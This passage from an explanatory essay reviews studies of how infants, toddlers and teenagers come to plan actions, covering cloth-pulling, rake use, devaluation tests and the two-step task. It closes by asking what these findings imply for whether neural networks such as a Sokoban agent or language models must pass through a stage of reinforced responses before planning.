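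Willatts found that nine-month-olds ignored an empty support, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation but doesn't exclude a heuristic such as "if a toy is on a cloth, pull the cloth". Giving babies several options is a stricter test. In another experiment by Fagard's group, 16-month-olds rarely picked the right string when only one of four was connected to the toy, though a crowded display may confuse even a baby who understands strings.

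Other evidence suggests that babies do use predictions by about their first birthday. According to Gerson and Woodward (2013), ten-month-olds reach for a ball faster when they are going to throw it than when they are going to place it somewhere. The next action affects the current one, much as a coming rhyme affects the earlier words in a line, though the babies could have learned the two sequences separately through practice. *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight* reports a result that is harder to explain this way. Babies who had learned how heavy a block was adjusted how hard they pulled a cloth with the block on it, applying their prediction of its weight to a new way of moving it.

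### Five babies and a rake

Fagard and colleagues watched five babies learn to use a rake, testing them roughly monthly from the age of 12 months. When the researchers attached a toy to the rake, every baby got the toy on the first trial and looked at it while pulling. When the toy lay loose in front of the rake's head, the babies often got it but didn't seem to know why. If a pull brought the toy only part of the way, they often reached for it by hand instead of pulling again. When the toy lay to one side of the rake, they didn't start to fetch it deliberately until between 16 and 20 months of age.

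If reward gradually builds this skill, babies should knock the toy with the rake more and more often before they succeed, since some of those knocks will bring it closer. Fagard and colleagues expected this increase but did not find it. The babies began trying to fetch the toy fairly suddenly, and once they did, they corrected clumsy movements within the same session. With only five babies and monthly visits, the researchers could have missed a gradual change, and the babies may have practised with other objects at home.

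The study is also relevant to the view that people learn planning from one another. After a baby failed, an adult showed her how to use the rake. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* reports that no baby successfully copied this before 18 months, which is about when babies solve the problem anyway. A baby may need to understand roughly what the rake is for before a demonstration can help. But Fagard and colleagues also mention an experiment in which babies watched a parent use the rake several times at weekly intervals, and succeeded between two weeks and two months earlier than usual. These babies had never handled the rake themselves, so reward for handling it can't explain their earlier success.

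### Bored with a cartoon

In the cloth and rake tasks, the baby can see the toy, so the sight of it may trigger her response. Devaluation tests avoid this problem by hiding the outcome. In 2008, Klossek, Russell and Dickinson gave toddlers a touch screen with two icons that each played clips from a different cartoon. They then showed the clips from one cartoon repeatedly until the children preferred the other. After that, they let the children touch the icons again, but with no clips playing.

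Jacquey and colleagues found that children aged 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months favoured the icon for the cartoon they weren't tired of. Those aged 16 to 27 months didn't, even though they had also come to prefer that cartoon.

Kenward and colleagues tested in 2009 whether the task was too complicated for the youngest children. They taught each child one action with one result, made that result more attractive to some of the children, and then let them all repeat the action without any result appearing. The children for whom the result had been made more attractive performed the action more than the others did at 24 months, but not at 14 or 19 months.

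The two experiments may not really disagree about two-year-olds, even though the age group that failed in 2008 included 24-month-olds. Children in that group were up to 11 months apart in age, so the oldest may have succeeded even though the group as a whole failed. One action is also easier to remember than two.

A later experiment with the cartoons is harder to fit into a sequence of ages. Researchers trained 42 children, most of them about three and a half, for around six minutes. Half always saw both icons and could choose between them. The others saw one icon at a time, but earned about the same number of clips from each cartoon. In the test, the children who had had a choice favoured the icon for the fresher cartoon, while the others touched both icons about equally.

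Some children of three and a half failed a devaluation test, although Kenward's two-year-olds had passed one after learning a single action. The procedures differed in several ways, but age alone doesn't determine the result. Practising one icon at a time may have produced a habit within six minutes. Alternatively, touching the icon may never have been goal-directed for these children, in which case a simple response came first, at least in this small task. A single test after training can't show which explanation is right.

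### Knowing what an action does without using it

Jacquey and colleagues conclude that children become truly goal-directed only towards the end of their second year. The devaluation results allow a weaker conclusion, that younger children don't reliably use what they know in this kind of test. In another experiment in their review, babies learned that looking left produced one sound and looking right produced another. When 12-month-olds later heard one of the sounds, they tended to look to the matching side. Seven-month-olds didn't, but their pupils widened when they looked the wrong way, a sign of surprise. They seem to have learned the connection without being able to use it to choose where to look.

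Behaviour learned from reward can also be mistaken for prediction. Six- and eight-month-olds who could make a picture appear by looking at a red disc soon began looking towards the picture's location before it appeared. They may have predicted the result of their own action, but a simulated learner trained only by reward did the same thing, because it had learned that looking there after seeing the disc was rewarding. Looking to the right place early is therefore weak evidence that a baby has a world model.

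Toddlers might fail a devaluation test because they forget which icon plays which cartoon. They are unlikely to forget within minutes that the icons play cartoons, since eighteen-month-olds can remember for about three months that an action has an effect. They might also fail because they can't hold back a response that the icon invites, so a child could know that the left icon plays the boring cartoon and still touch it. Jacquey and colleagues suggest that the slow growth of this kind of inhibition may partly explain the ages at which children pass.

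Children begin to pass these tests at around two, when their language is also developing quickly. If speech changes practical thinking, as Vygotsky and Luria argued, this language growth could be part of why they improve, even if their stock of reinforced responses stays the same.

### Planning that is still growing at 14

Older children and teenagers can play the two-step task, in which a player's choices after a rare move show whether they are planning. Vaghi, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020), in *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control*, cite earlier studies that found only weak planning in young children and more in adolescents and young adults. Comparing people of different ages can mislead, though, because the groups may differ in ways other than age.

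Vaghi and colleagues therefore tested 569 people aged 14 to 24, then tested them again about 18 months later. Their choices showed more planning the second time, and the youngest improved fastest, so the growth may level off in late adolescence. People with higher IQs planned more but didn't improve faster.

Practice with the game could have produced the same improvement. The researchers checked this in 53 participants who had also played six months after their first session. A practice effect should have been strongest then, while the game was still relatively fresh, but these participants showed no detectable gain until the session at 18 months. The group was small, so the result makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

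The model-free influence on choices was stronger in older participants than in younger ones, whereas it should have declined with age if planning gradually replaced reinforced responses. It also appeared to rise within individuals between sessions, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Planning and the model-free influence were both already present in the group at the first session, so the study can't show which develops first, but it gives no sign that one replaces the other.

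The teenagers who reported more compulsive traits at the start gained less in planning over the next 18 months, but the teenagers' initial planning didn't predict later changes in compulsivity. The relationship between compulsive traits and smaller gains in planning was weak, and other differences between the participants could have contributed to it.

### A game in which planning hardly pays

Young children may be able to plan but have little reason to in the original two-step task, because planning earns almost no extra reward there. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gave this result across a wide range of learning speeds and degrees of randomness in choice.

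Suppose, for example, that the better option on the green screen wins 60% of the time and the better option on the yellow screen wins 50%. Choosing left leads to green 70% of the time, so it wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of rounds. Choosing right wins 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 53%. Even a player who knows all the probabilities would win only four more rounds in 100, on average, by always choosing left rather than right. Real players have to estimate the chances of winning from a few results while those chances keep changing, which reduces the advantage further.

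When the researchers redesigned the task so that planning did earn more, people planned more without being told to. An increase in planning with age on the original task could therefore mean that older players are better able to plan or more willing to make an effort for very little gain. The same small prize may also matter more at one age than at another. To compare abilities fairly, researchers would need a version in which planning earns more and a prize that every age group wants about equally.

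Misunderstanding the rules can even make a planner look model-free. Suppose a child chooses left, lands on yellow by a rare move, and wins. If she thinks the computer has switched the routes, so that left now leads to yellow, she will choose left again to get back there. She has predicted an outcome and acted on the prediction, but the usual analysis will count her choice as model-free. To follow the game properly, she has to know that the routes stay the same while the chances of winning change, and remember her last choice, the screen it led to and the result. Younger children are likely to find this harder, whatever their ability to plan.

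### From a child to a network

The evidence from children better supports the view that planning starts early and widens as capacity grows than the view that a separate stage of reinforced responses ends when planning begins. Reinforced responses seem to come first in a loose sense, because babies learn to move a mobile months before they show convincing signs of planning. But an experimenter can detect reinforcement as soon as a baby kicks more, whereas a strict test of planning requires a child to remember an absent outcome, recall how much she now wants it and resist a familiar response. Some of the apparent delay must come from this difference.

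Planning also develops gradually. According to *Tool mastering today*, a review of research on tool use, children begin to work back from a goal to a suitable movement at around their first birthday. Preschoolers still tend to stick to familiar ways of handling tools and often have no other plan when these fail, and children have trouble solving problems systematically until adolescence. Earlier reinforced responses may help this development, but the infant studies don't show that planning is built from them.

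Even a clear sequence in babies would be uncertain evidence about machines, because similar behaviour can come from different designs. Jacquey and colleagues describe a simulated baby with two jointed arms and touch sensors along its body. On each trial it selects a goal, such as a touch on its chest, and makes a movement that at first is unrelated to that goal. If the resulting touch matches the goal, the match acts as a reward and strengthens the movement for that goal. An observer would see flailing followed by accurate reaching, much as in the juice story, but the simulated baby had goals before it had any successful responses. It doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it goes straight from a goal to a movement without comparing alternatives.

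A baby also needs months to learn to control her arms before she can carry out a plan to fetch something. In one experiment, three-month-olds who couldn't yet grasp objects wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. After two weeks of daily sessions, they explored objects more than babies without this training. Many networks don't have to learn to control a body first. The Sokoban network, for example, can make every legal move from the start.

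The training signals differ too. Babies learn by watching and by repeating whatever interests them, as well as from food and comfort. The Sokoban network learned only from a reward its designers specified, while a base language model learns from text without being rewarded for its own responses. An early stage of reinforced behaviour in babies therefore doesn't imply that a language model must go through one.

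Finally, children don't start from random connections, and their brains change physically as they learn. Newborns already notice some of the effects of their own movements. In the teenagers that Vaghi and colleagues studied, some connections involving deep brain structures were strong at 14 and weakened over the following years. A child who begins to pass a planning test at two may do so because of learning, growth or both. The Sokoban network began with no knowledge of the game and kept the same layout throughout training, so its ability to plan must have come from changes to its weights.
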